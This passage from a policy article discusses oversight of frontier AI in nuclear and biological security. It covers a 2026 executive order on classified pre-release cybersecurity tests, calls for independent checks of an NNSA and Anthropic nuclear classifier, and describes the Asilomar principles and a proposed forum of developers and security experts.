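In June 2026 the government issued an executive order creating a more formal system of classified tests, but for AI's cybersecurity capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the order asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the secret standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation's article objects that nobody outside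 can catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities assess the standards independently.

The same objection applies to the nuclear classifier. The NNSA supplied the warning signs and then judged whether the classifier had applied them correctly, while Anthropic wrote the test prompts and announced the results. A third group with security clearances could check both organisations' work without publishing any secrets. The public would still have to trust that group's conclusions, but would no longer depend entirely on the two organisations that built the classifier.

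### The Asilomar principles

In April 2026, more than 100 experts from universities, governments, research institutions and AI companies met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), published that June, contains seven principles. The five organisers adopted the principles after listening to the discussions, so these do not commit the companies or governments whose staff attended.

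Under the fourth principle, AI developers should assess a model's new abilities before releasing it, and consider whether it could lower practical barriers to making weapons or change anyone's reasons for wanting them. As the risks grow, developers should support stronger oversight. Their legal and financial obligations should also put preventing human extinction first, which would be a large change for a company with shareholders.

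Governments have more to do under the other principles. Humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI that monitors nuclear activities must meet existing standards of evidence and accountability, and must not disclose information that would help someone build a weapon. Nuclear sites need protection against attacks that use AI, including attempts to steal material. Under the sixth principle, measures to restrict dangerous capabilities should be paired with efforts to reduce the incentives for acquiring them, which is close to what Kemp recommended for export controls.

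The principles set no thresholds or deadlines and do not specify who would enforce them. The organisers describe them as a first statement and expect to refine them. In the companion article *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They think companies may be the first to notice a new ability, but that weapons experts are needed to judge whether it creates a concrete danger.

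Such a forum for nuclear weapons would need members with security clearances and a government willing to share what it knows. A developer that took the fourth principle seriously could test its model on public physics and on the security of nuclear sites, but it could not tell on its own whether the model had derived a weapons secret.
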